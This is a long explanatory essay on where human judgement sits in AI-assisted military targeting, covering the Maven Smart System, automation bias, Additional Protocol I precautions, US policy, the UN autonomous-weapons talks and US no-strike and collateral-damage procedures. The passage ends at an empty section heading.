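# Human judgement in machine-speed military targeting: rules, holds and the decision screen

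## Where do people make decisions in a machine-speed targeting pipeline?

Military targeting means choosing what to attack in a war and how to attack each target. Western armed forces organise it as a chain of steps, the targeting pipeline, which runs from collecting intelligence to attacking a target and assessing the result. For most of its history, people did this work by hand. They watched drone video, typed what they saw into spreadsheets, copied coordinates from one computer system to another and gave the finished file to an officer. Over the past decade, the United States, Israel and Ukraine have shifted much of this work to software that finds objects in images, proposes or ranks targets and suggests weapons, much faster than anyone can check. Officials say a human still decides. That may be true, but it leaves open which decisions people make, because a single air strike involves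 many decisions, made by different people weeks apart.

Most of this software consists of decision-support systems, which give people information or recommendations but do not themselves release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system, as usually defined, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. This definition, which *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls expansive, covers the automatic guns that most navies have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, as well as many loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target). The public argument about AI in Gaza and Iran is mainly about decision support. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon and which US forces used heavily in the 2026 war with Iran.

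The American military publishes its targeting doctrine, so outsiders can see how the chain is supposed to work. The main text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). A newer manual, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025), uses a similar six-phase cycle. Both distinguish deliberate targeting, which handles planned targets days or weeks ahead, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets within hours when they turn up too late for deliberate targeting.

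### A planned target

Work on a fixed target, such as a military compound that has stood in the same place for years, begins long before anyone plans an attack. Analysts study the enemy's air defences or fuel supply as a system, work out which parts matter, and open an electronic folder on the compound. This can take months. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018), which draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners, a Pentagon intelligence specialist says that intelligence makes up 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Software was introduced at this stage first. In 2017 video analysts were spending 80 percent of their time looking, counting and typing, and the Pentagon set up Project Maven to relieve them of that work. Computer-vision models now make the first pass over much of the imagery and label what they detect, and an analyst reviews the label.

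Next, someone ought to ask whether the compound really is what the analysts took it for. The term for this is vetting, and in US joint doctrine it is optional. A commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity or that civilians may also use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting everything, because it would strain the agencies, and a doubtful answer does not bind the commander. (Ekelhof, writing mostly about NATO practice, thinks it important to vet every target, and warns that failing to do so could lead to violations of the laws of war.)

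Validation leaves less room for choice. A board or similar body checks that attacking the compound would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a state's orders to its forces on when, where and against whom they may use force. The compound must meet every condition to go onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if, say, nobody may hit it without first consulting another agency. Hospitals, schools and embassies belong on a no-strike list. Specialists then choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby, using software that predates the current wave of AI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that nobody should decide on a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and cases above a set level of concern go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

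The joint force commander then approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list, which sometimes has more targets than the available forces can attack. The compound is one line on that list. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human reviewers look again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A reviewer who notices something odd would normally ask for computer vision to compare older and newer satellite images. On that account, nobody runs the comparison unless a person first suspects a problem.

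The person at the end of the chain can have surprisingly little to do. Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, follows an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a compound with satellite-guided bombs on a night of cloud and heavy rain. The pilot receives a description, coordinates and a damage estimate, flies to within the weapon's range, and presses the release when the computer indicates the moment. The pilot probably never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and performs no legal analysis. Under doctrine, crews and controllers are supposed to confirm the earlier decisions during execution, and they can change or cancel the attack until the bombs are released, but that depends on someone learning something new.

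Bad weather also makes it harder to assess the damage after a strike. A pilot above the clouds can report little more than a hit, and analysts have to find out the rest from other sources. Maven can store the damage reports, and Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it can also go through them and produce new target lists within minutes, which starts the cycle again.

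### A fleeting target

A mobile missile launcher that leaves its shelter may be gone within the hour. The Joint Chiefs of Staff prescribe six quick steps for such a target: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the find step, a sensor detects something and a person has to decide whether it needs attacking now, can wait for the planned process, or is not a target. If it is not a target, staff discard it or add it to the no-strike list. If nobody can tell yet, the search continues. Software is now used in this sorting. Ekelhof described an American intelligence project, already under way in 2018, to train a program to recognise normal activity around mobile launchers and alert an analyst whenever one shifted to a threatening posture.

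To fix the launcher, operators point more sensors at it. They need its exact position, an estimate of how long it will stay there, and positive identification, meaning they are as certain as the rules of engagement require that it is what they think it is. Then they track it. If they lose it, they have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again too.

The target step includes nearly all the work that took weeks for the compound: checking the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimating damage, choosing a weapon and getting approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that this can be slow, and that staff may know a fleeting target in less detail than a planned one, although the same general standards apply. They recommend settling as much as possible beforehand. A commander decides which kinds of target count as urgent, what identification they require, how much risk is acceptable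 and who may approve a strike. Authority should then go to whichever command post has the best information about the situation. When the launcher appears, the officer on shift is therefore largely checking whether it fits a decision that someone more senior made earlier.

The unit that will fire gets its order, and identification continues throughout the attack in case something changes. A quick damage check follows, and a confirmed miss may lead to a second shot. Where one aircraft carries both the camera and the weapon, a single crew may carry out the whole sequence with a much shorter approval. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist and the author of a book on Project Maven, gave an example of the pace in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). After Russia's invasion in 2022, the Americans told Ukraine about a suspected Russian mobile launcher, and the Ukrainians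 hit it 18 minutes later.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate these systems ask whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. A person is in the loop when nothing happens unless that person approves it, which is approval mode. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, for example, a user picks a detected target and something to strike it with, then orders the strike. A person is on the loop when the system acts unless the person stops it in time, which is veto mode. Under the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, quoted in Heller (2023), such systems are autonomous even though an operator can override them, because they need no further input after activation. The Phalanx gun on warships and the Patriot air-defence battery can both fire on their own, since an incoming missile leaves little time for anyone to approve a shot. A human is out of the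 loop when nobody can step in between activation and attack.

If the reviewer is busy, unsure or looking at another screen and does not respond, the attack goes ahead in veto mode but not in approval mode. Other things being equal, approval mode is therefore safer for people on the ground, but the label applies however much a single consent covers. Ekelhof mentions aircraft that automatically release flares and chaff when they detect a threat, after the crew has flicked one "consent" switch at the start of the mission. A commander who signs a target list is in the loop for every target on it in a somewhat similar sense.

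Approval mode also guarantees only that somebody pressed the button, perhaps because the machine recommended it. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, where they act on bad guidance. An analyst makes an error of omission by overlooking a family at the edge of the picture because the software drew no box around them. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a strike on the wrong truck because the software labelled it a launcher. Agreeing with the machine doesn't by itself prove either error, since a reviewer who usually accepts the output of a very accurate system may be right to do so.

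People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. A standing order to distrust the screen would therefore not solve the problem.

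### What Maven does, and how much faster it is

Project Maven is the Pentagon programme, and the Maven Smart System is the screen that users work on. Manson describes the screen as "Google Earth for war", a map covered in dots, each with coordinates, elevation and a note of what is there and whose side it is on. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works in more detail. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around a possible target in live satellite or drone imagery. The user selects it, and the system proposes aircraft or other assets that could strike it and compares them by time, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Large language models answer questions in plain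 English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude did this work until 2026, when the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove it after a contract dispute.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that one system now does what used to take eight or nine, with people moving detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said his analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. This is the best argument for the software, because if the time it saves was spent fetching and copying data, human judgement loses nothing and may gain. CSIS goes further and says Maven can speed up decisions without any sacrifice of rigour or judgement, but its evidence is about speed. It cites Manson's book, in which an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence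 Agency credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain.

The most quoted figure concerns staffing and comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco's 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reported that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in American military history. Probasco's team had interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise.

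The comparison is about efficiency in exercises that progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. It does not measure how often the twenty people picked the wrong target, or how long any of them looked before agreeing. The two headcounts also may not be comparable, since one counts the members of a cell and the other counts the staff behind a cell. The figure's meaning has also changed in retelling. Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, write that Maven cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. But 100 is the ratio of the headcounts, and it is hard to see how a corps that matched the old cell's performance could also have been 100 times faster.

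Other measures of speed are not directly comparable. An officer of the corps told C4ISRNET in 2024 that his people could now pass a target in under a minute. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has said that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for about two thousand targets in two weeks. He is selling the product, and his baseline differs from Probasco's. Army leaders hope to choose or dismiss targets at a rate of a thousand decisions an hour, but nobody has shown this in combat. At that rate, twenty people sharing the work evenly would have 72 seconds for each decision, and a single officer approving every decision would have 3.6 seconds.

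### How much is left for the last person to decide

Ekelhof thinks it is a mistake to search for the decisive moment. Diplomats at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have mostly asked whether an operator has "meaningful human control" over a weapon at the time of use, and have assumed that in ordinary operations the operator does. Her F-16 example casts doubt on that assumption. A human flies the aircraft and the mission involves little or no AI, yet the pilot presses a switch when prompted by a computer, to attack a target hidden by cloud. Either conventional bombing already lacks human control, or people exercise it elsewhere in the process.

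She concludes that people exercise control when they set objectives, develop and approve targets, estimate civilian harm and write the restrictions, often before anyone has chosen a weapon. She calls this distributed control, and argued for it again in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Software with no connection to a weapon can therefore matter more than software that steers one. A program that filters the data, or attaches a label such as "combatant" or "hostile intent", shapes what every later person in the chain believes they are looking at.

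In an interview with Democracy Now!, Manson described a design decision from the early days of Project Maven. The project aimed to distinguish men, women and children, but Microsoft's engineers found it too hard to make their model tell finer categories apart and settled for two, people and vehicles. The models have since improved, but while that choice stood, later reviewers could not tell from the label whether a "person" was a child. Someone also has to choose how confident the software must be before it draws a box, and which officer has authority to approve what. Other people have fixed the list, the data, the categories and the threshold by the time a case reaches the last approver, who may only be able to answer yes or no to the question they framed.

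Others have reached similar views. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, had already argued that in many situations forces could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided that humans following steps like NATO's still decide when and how to use them. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* traces human control back to the developers who design a weapon and the planner who authorises its use in a given area. CNA (2018), a research organisation that studies American military operations, concluded that safeguards concentrated on the trigger pull would not adequately protect civilians. This conclusion has the strongest support because it is based on recent battlefield experience.

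Others, by contrast, demand that the law require meaningful human control over each individual attack, a demand that Amoroso and Tamburrini trace to the British campaign group Article 36 in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. The argument is that people early in the chain decide about a category, or about a place as it was on an earlier day, and only the last approver sees the circumstances of the actual attack, including the time and who is in the street. Ekelhof herself gives the example of insurgents who use a hospital as a command centre. A week later they may have moved on and local people may have started to return, so an approval that was sound when it was given would be disastrous to act on now.

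The reply seems right about when a check has to happen, but less convincing about who can make it. The F-16 pilot was last in the process, but saw cloud. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have the controlling agency share the work of identification up to and during the attack, so the person with the most recent view may be an analyst in an operations centre. That analyst can't protect anyone without a quick way to stop the strike. In her ICRC post, Ekelhof grants that the pilot's role looks minor in her example but insists that it is not negligible.

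But her argument dates from 2018, when control was spread over many people partly because the work was. Probasco's comparison gives some idea of how far software could reduce their number. If most of the 2,000 were fetching and copying data, as Cukor's 97 percent would suggest, removing them need not remove much judgement. Still, people who copy coordinates by hand occasionally notice a wrong one, and a cell of twenty has fewer chances to do so. More of the checking then falls to the last approver, who may be seeing the case for the first time, already labelled.

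## What do law and official policy require of the person who approves an attack?

An officer who approves a strike on a target that software has already labelled still has legal duties. The most detailed ones are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", however the target came to their attention, so the officer cannot pass the duties to the software or to whoever bought it. Lawyers disagree about how much checking the officer must do personally when a machine has already done some.

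### The duties in Additional Protocol I

The officer must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, such as a hospital's. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A label covers only part of this, and it may be out of date by the time of the attack, like the approval in Ekelhof's hospital example.

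Article 50 requires the officer to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Article 52 sets a narrower rule for objects. It covers those that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship, but not a radar mast. When in doubt about an object it covers, the officer must presume that nobody is using it for military action.

Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it would apply the rule on people only where substantial doubt remained after the commander had assessed the information. Nobody has turned "substantial" into a percentage, so a confidence score of 80 percent on a screen has no settled legal meaning.

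Under the rule of proportionality, the officer must not approve an attack on even a verified military target if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and they have no common unit. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but not how many deaths destroying a radar would justify. Planners must also choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit.

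Finally, an attack has to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The clause does not name who must stop it, but the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol takes it to apply chiefly to the people carrying out the attack, since they are the most likely to see that something has changed. An officer who approves a strike and learns ten minutes later that a bus has pulled up outside the target still has a duty under this clause if the aircraft can be reached.

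Switzerland declared that the planning duties bound only commanders at battalion level or above, but withdrew the declaration in 2005. It is therefore hard to argue that these duties don't apply to a captain on night shift who has authority to approve strikes.

### States outside the Protocol

Most states, including Russia and Ukraine, have joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel, Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan have not, but customary law still binds them. Customary law consists of rules that states follow in practice because they accept them as legal obligations. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law includes the duties to verify targets, weigh proportionality and cancel attacks when the facts change. American officials have criticised the study's method, but they accept that their forces must take feasible precautions and refrain from disproportionate attacks.

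In June 1998, during the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Eritrean aircraft attacking the airport at Mekele, in northern Ethiopia, also bombed a neighbourhood with a school in it. Eritrea was not a party to the Protocol, but the claims commission that the two countries set up after the war judged the raid by Article 57 as customary law. The commission did not find that the pilots had meant to hit civilians, and it could not establish exactly what had gone wrong, though possibly the aiming computers had wrong data. In 2004 it nevertheless held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. A state can therefore break the rule through bad data and poor preparation, even if nobody can identify a guilty individual.

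Pentagon policy has been less consistent on how to treat people and objects whose status is in doubt. The Law of War Manual, issued in 2015 and updated in 2016, stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status for people or objects. Commanders could act in good faith on the information they had, but not on hypothetical or speculative grounds. The Pentagon reversed this default in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

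The manual's revision is a real change for a reviewer with an ambiguous picture. The question used to be whether an honest officer could think the target military, but now the officer must presume the target is protected and needs information to overcome that presumption. The revision does not settle how strong the information must be. A classifier's label is information, so a lawyer defending a strike could argue that the label alone "indicates" a military objective. The manual also gives the Pentagon's own view of the law, which a later administration can rewrite.

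### What is feasible in eight seconds

States have mostly understood "feasible" to mean practicable, or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain adopted this reading when it ratified the Protocol, and the United States and Israel accepted almost the same words in a separate treaty on landmines. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign and called the duty "high but not absolute". It added that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and must direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets.

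Courts then judge the decision by the standard of a reasonable commander. In the Galić case of 2003, which concerned the siege of Sarajevo, the same tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. An officer is therefore judged on the information available at the time, not in hindsight, and this includes relevant information the officer could easily have opened but didn't.

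Suppose an approver has eight seconds to decide. If a missile is about to hit the ship, a quick look at its speed, height and heading may be all that is feasible. If the target is a warehouse that has stood in the same place for ten years, the time limit exists only because someone chose how many cases to process an hour. It would be odd if an armed force could reduce its legal duty by setting itself a faster schedule.

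A serious objection is that military considerations count towards feasibility, and a commander may have good reason to hit hundreds of targets on the first night, before the enemy can disperse or fire back. This argument is reasonably strong for missile launchers but weak for the warehouse. In either case, it justifies only the pace of the strikes, since staff could have checked most fixed targets weeks earlier.

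The duty to do everything feasible also binds whoever sets the pace of attacks, because that person is planning attacks too. A lieutenant given eight seconds and one button may have done everything feasible in that position while the state has not, much as in the Mekele case. Individual criminal guilt is separate and usually requires proof of what the person knew or intended.

The reasonable-commander test is harder to apply when the commander knows how often the software errs. If a tool is right 95 percent of the time and lists 200 targets, the commander knows that about ten are probably wrong, but not which ten. Having people check the targets is a feasible way to find some of the errors, and Article 57 seems to favour it because the duty is to do what is feasible, not to reach a tolerable error rate. It could be argued against this that each target is 95 percent certain, which is better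 than many wartime identifications. The case for checking also weakens as the time for it runs out, and weakens further if people looking at the same pictures would introduce more errors than they removed.

### When the machine has already checked

One argument against relying on an unexamined output is that officers must verify "the objectives to be attacked". That duty applies to the particular building about to be attacked, and a good average score on past buildings is only evidence about the tool. If the officer's only evidence is the recommendation, approving it adds no information. Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, worry that the speed and scale of these systems, combined with automation bias, can erode the human judgement on which the precautions depend. On that view, the danger is greatest in decisions about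 proportionality and doubt, which require the officer to weigh things as well as recognise them.

Commanders have always relied on other people's reports. The F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's example verified nothing personally, and few lawyers would call that strike unlawful for this reason alone. The Protocol does not prescribe a method of verification. If a tested program spots signs of civilian life that a tired analyst misses, using it helps the commander comply. If such a program is available and takes a minute to run, failing to run it may itself breach the duty to do everything feasible. The Yugoslavia committee's remark about using technical means also suggests this.

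So a critic has to explain why a program's output deserves more suspicion than a sergeant's report. One decent reason is that an officer can ask the sergeant what he saw and how well he saw it, whereas a program's label may arrive without the evidence for it. Another is that a fault in a model can repeat across hundreds of cases, while sergeants tend to make different mistakes from one another. However, engineers can measure a program's error rate before anyone uses it, and armies rarely measure the error rates of sergeants.

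NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 supports both camps. American intelligence officers had used an unsound method to locate a Yugoslav arms agency and picked the wrong building. Databases that should have caught the mistake lacked the embassy's current address. The committee thought that neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should face criminal responsibility, because others had given them wrong information. This supports the view that an approver may rely in good faith on the system upstream. But the United States paid compensation, and the case also shows that a second review is of little use if it relies on the same outdated record as the first, since several checks failed together because of the same gap in their data.

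Software can arguably do much of the verifying if the force has tested it on this kind of target in similar conditions, the data are recent, and the approver knows where the software tends to fail. The approver must still be able to see contrary evidence and act on it. If a recommendation meets none of these conditions, and nobody checked the target despite having time, it is hard to see how anyone did everything feasible to verify it. No international court has yet ruled on a strike that depended on such a recommendation, so this position remains an argument from older cases.

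### The American directive and the Political Declaration

Official policies add to these duties, but the best-known ones concern weapons rather than the software that proposes targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to make sure that the people commanding and operating them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. American officials say that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that no single level suits every weapon and situation. The crew of an air-defence gun may need to exercise judgement only when switching it on, while a drone hunting vehicles in a town would require more human judgement.

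The sentence governs design, so a weapon can satisfy it by allowing an officer to exercise judgement, whether or not the officer does so in a given attack. The directive separately requires those who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Most autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised defences for ships and bases.

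The directive covers decision support only marginally. Its category of semi-autonomous weapons includes systems that find, cue and prioritise targets, so long as a person selects which ones to engage. But a stand-alone screen such as Maven's is not a weapon, and the directive does not clearly require a senior review before an army starts using one to build target lists. An office could therefore face more scrutiny for buying an autonomous drone than for buying the software that fills a pilot's target list.

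The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, applies more broadly. It covers military AI in general, including decision support. Under it, states should train people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits, make judgements that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. Of these policies, it comes closest to describing the job of the officer at the screen. However, it is voluntary, provides for no inspections and leaves each state to judge its own training.

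"Meaningful human control", a phrase from the UN talks, has no agreed definition. In its broadest sense it could apply to a rushed approval as well as to an unsupervised drone, but the talks have dealt with autonomous weapons. Even the ICRC, which wants a treaty to preserve such control, thinks existing law requires less than the phrase suggests. According to an automatic transcript published under the heading of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate agreed in September that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

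### What the UN experts agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts under the convention (the GGE on LAWS) drafted elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The December 2025 version of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. Its recommended measures include limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. They also include a way to switch the weapon off in time, understandable interfaces and steps against automation bias.

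Delegations disagreed over the order of the words. By September the chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, had changed the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old wording encouraged people to read it as requiring continuous human control over a weapon while it operates. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the control a state exercises, and that human judgement in applying the law is the essential element. It cited Article 57, under which people must judge expected harm and anticipated advantage. Greece preferred the original order but could accept the new one, since the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Portugal had said that control must be inherently human.

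One proposed edit called for people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected on practical grounds that an air-defence system may have only seconds to meet an incoming threat, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The objection is fair for air defence but less persuasive for weapons that search an area for an hour, which is presumably why Bangladesh worried that control exercised "indirectly" could become remote or procedural.

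The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it the following week, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it included a definition of the weapons, a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures on risk and accountability. In a United Nations transcript from the last week of the talks, he explains that he cut a paragraph from the draft because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the loss of that paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things, and later complained about last-minute changes by a few delegations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening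 the text.

Turkey stated for the record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate added that each "must" applied to a state only to the extent of its existing duties, and noted that Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I. She also said that Turkey was not accepting the wording as settled customary law. States that agree on the words may therefore still disagree considerably about what they require.

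The definition determines which systems this applies to. The December draft covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The ICRC (2026) called the version in the July draft workable and warned against narrowing it. According to in den Bosch, speaking on the last day, the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. An air-defence battery with both an automatic setting and an approval setting would presumably meet the definition even while its crew approves each shot. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the weapon selects. A weapon that selects within a class still meets the definition.

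The new, more specific guidance does not cover decision-support systems. If a program picks a house, an officer approves it in a few seconds and an aircraft bombs it, none of the agreed measures on target types, interfaces or automation bias applies to the program. They would apply if the same program were connected to a drone that attacked without human approval, even though the officer in the first case may have contributed almost nothing. The older duties in Article 57 cover both strikes.

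### The November 2026 conference

The experts had recommended that the Convention's review conference endorse their elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty and warned that another round of deliberation would solve nothing.

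The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. According to JURIST, a legal news service, delegates gave the expert group a mandate to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. They did not authorise treaty negotiations. The new mandate is still a modest step forward, because the previous one, quoted in United Nations (2025), was only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument.

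About 100 countries had backed legally binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law was sufficient, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the agreement to hold talks a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

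The experts are due to draft the provisions and recommend a legal form by the end of 2028. Because the Convention works by consensus, any of the three opponents can still block a binding protocol then. Some observers and former military officials already want states to prepare a separate process outside the Convention, where a majority could go ahead without the opponents.

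## How are rules of engagement and legal checks turned into gates?

Armed forces turn the law and their government's own policy into gates, which are conditions that a proposed target must meet before it moves to the next step, so an officer on night shift does not work through Article 57 from first principles. Most forces keep the details secret. The fullest public account is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that the Pentagon wrote for its own staff and later released. Some of its numbers may have changed since, but it shows how a legal duty becomes a box on a form and what happens when nobody can fill it in.

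### Permission and identification

The first gate is whether the rules of engagement permit the attack. In the United States, the President or the Secretary of Defense approves the main rules for an operation, and commanders further down can usually tighten but not loosen them. If the government has declared an enemy force hostile, troops may attack it on identification alone. Otherwise, they may fire only in response to a hostile act or to hostile intent, which somebody has to infer from behaviour.

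To pass this gate, a target file needs a location, an account of what the target does, and a link to the commander's objectives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the analysis to stop if nobody has confirmed that the target is a valid military target under the rules. An officer who wants to hit something the rules exclude has to ask for different rules. Self-defence is the exception, because troops keep that right under any rules.

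A missing identification also stops the process. Each combatant command, such as Central Command, decides what evidence it requires, which may be visual recognition, electronic signals, biometric data or a mixture. Someone has to identify the target while building the file and again before the attack, and the instruction provides no waiver. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs reworded the first question of the harm analysis to show that identification is mainly the job of someone other than the harm analyst. The analyst only confirms that another person has done it, so an early mistake can pass this gate if the paperwork is in order.

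Misidentifying the target is the mistake that matters most. The Joint Chiefs concede in a footnote that it causes most collateral damage incidents. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. Later gates do little to compensate. If a supposed command post is really a family home, the harm estimate includes the neighbours but not the family.

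### The no-strike list

The American no-strike list is a set of database records. Every facility has a numeric code for its function, such as hospital or embassy, so a program can produce a first list for a whole country by searching for the protected codes. The most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. A second category covers homes, markets and public utilities. Staff must check every target against the latest list before an attack, including targets found only minutes earlier. Mapping software can show the list as an overlay.

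Normally only the combatant commander or a designated representative may change the status of an entry, and staff must log the time and the reason. Troops may attack a listed place without waiting for a status change if they are taking fire from it, or if the strike is urgent and intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the place for a military purpose. The exception for urgent strikes is wide, since almost any fleeting target is urgent, and it depends heavily on what counts as confirmation.

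If nobody ever recorded a school, the search returns no match and the target passes, whereas a missing identification would stop it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff partly guard against this by telling analysts to search imagery for protected sites missing from the list and by letting commands add unverified sites early. Staff must also assume that a clinic or school inside a military base still serves its protected purpose unless someone confirms otherwise. All these measures depend on a person looking. The records may also be messy, since Defense Intelligence Agency staff have to screen them for coordinates that mark only the centre of a city, several names for one building, and wrong function codes.

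Commands can also remove no-strike entries. When fighters take over a school, staff add a second, "hostile" code beside the original one. If the site shows no sign of returning to normal use after 12 months, commands should work to delete the no-strike record and keep only the target record. Intelligence staff should still keep the site under review.

### Estimating civilian harm

Analysts estimate harm in up to five stages. They first draw an area around the target wide enough to cover the effects of nearly any conventional American weapon. If the area contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. If it does, they repeat this with a more specific weapon and more restrictions on its use, which generally shrinks the area. They count people only in the fifth stage, using tables of how many are likely to be in a given type of building by day or night. A target that serves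 both military and civilian purposes always goes to the fifth stage.

In the first three stages, a "low" estimate means that an unprotected person standing outside the area has a less than 10 percent risk of serious wounds. The method leaves out passing cars and pedestrians, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions. Commanders do not have to use it for many direct-fire weapons, such as tank guns. The Joint Chiefs warn against treating the results as "ground truth".

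The imagery behind an estimate should be no more than 90 days old. The joint force commander or a formally designated representative can extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change around the target. If no imagery is recent enough, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk, but the strike may still go ahead. For a fleeting target, the aircrew or a controller on the ground can give a quick spoken estimate, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded mode.

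A high estimate moves the decision to someone more senior, but it is debatable whether the estimate is a gate. The Joint Chiefs do not want anyone to use it as the "sole justification to impede or delay fires" on a lawful target. CICDE (2014), the French forces' joint doctrine centre, likewise presents its method as a decision aid rather than a restrictive framework.

### Approval authority and legal advice

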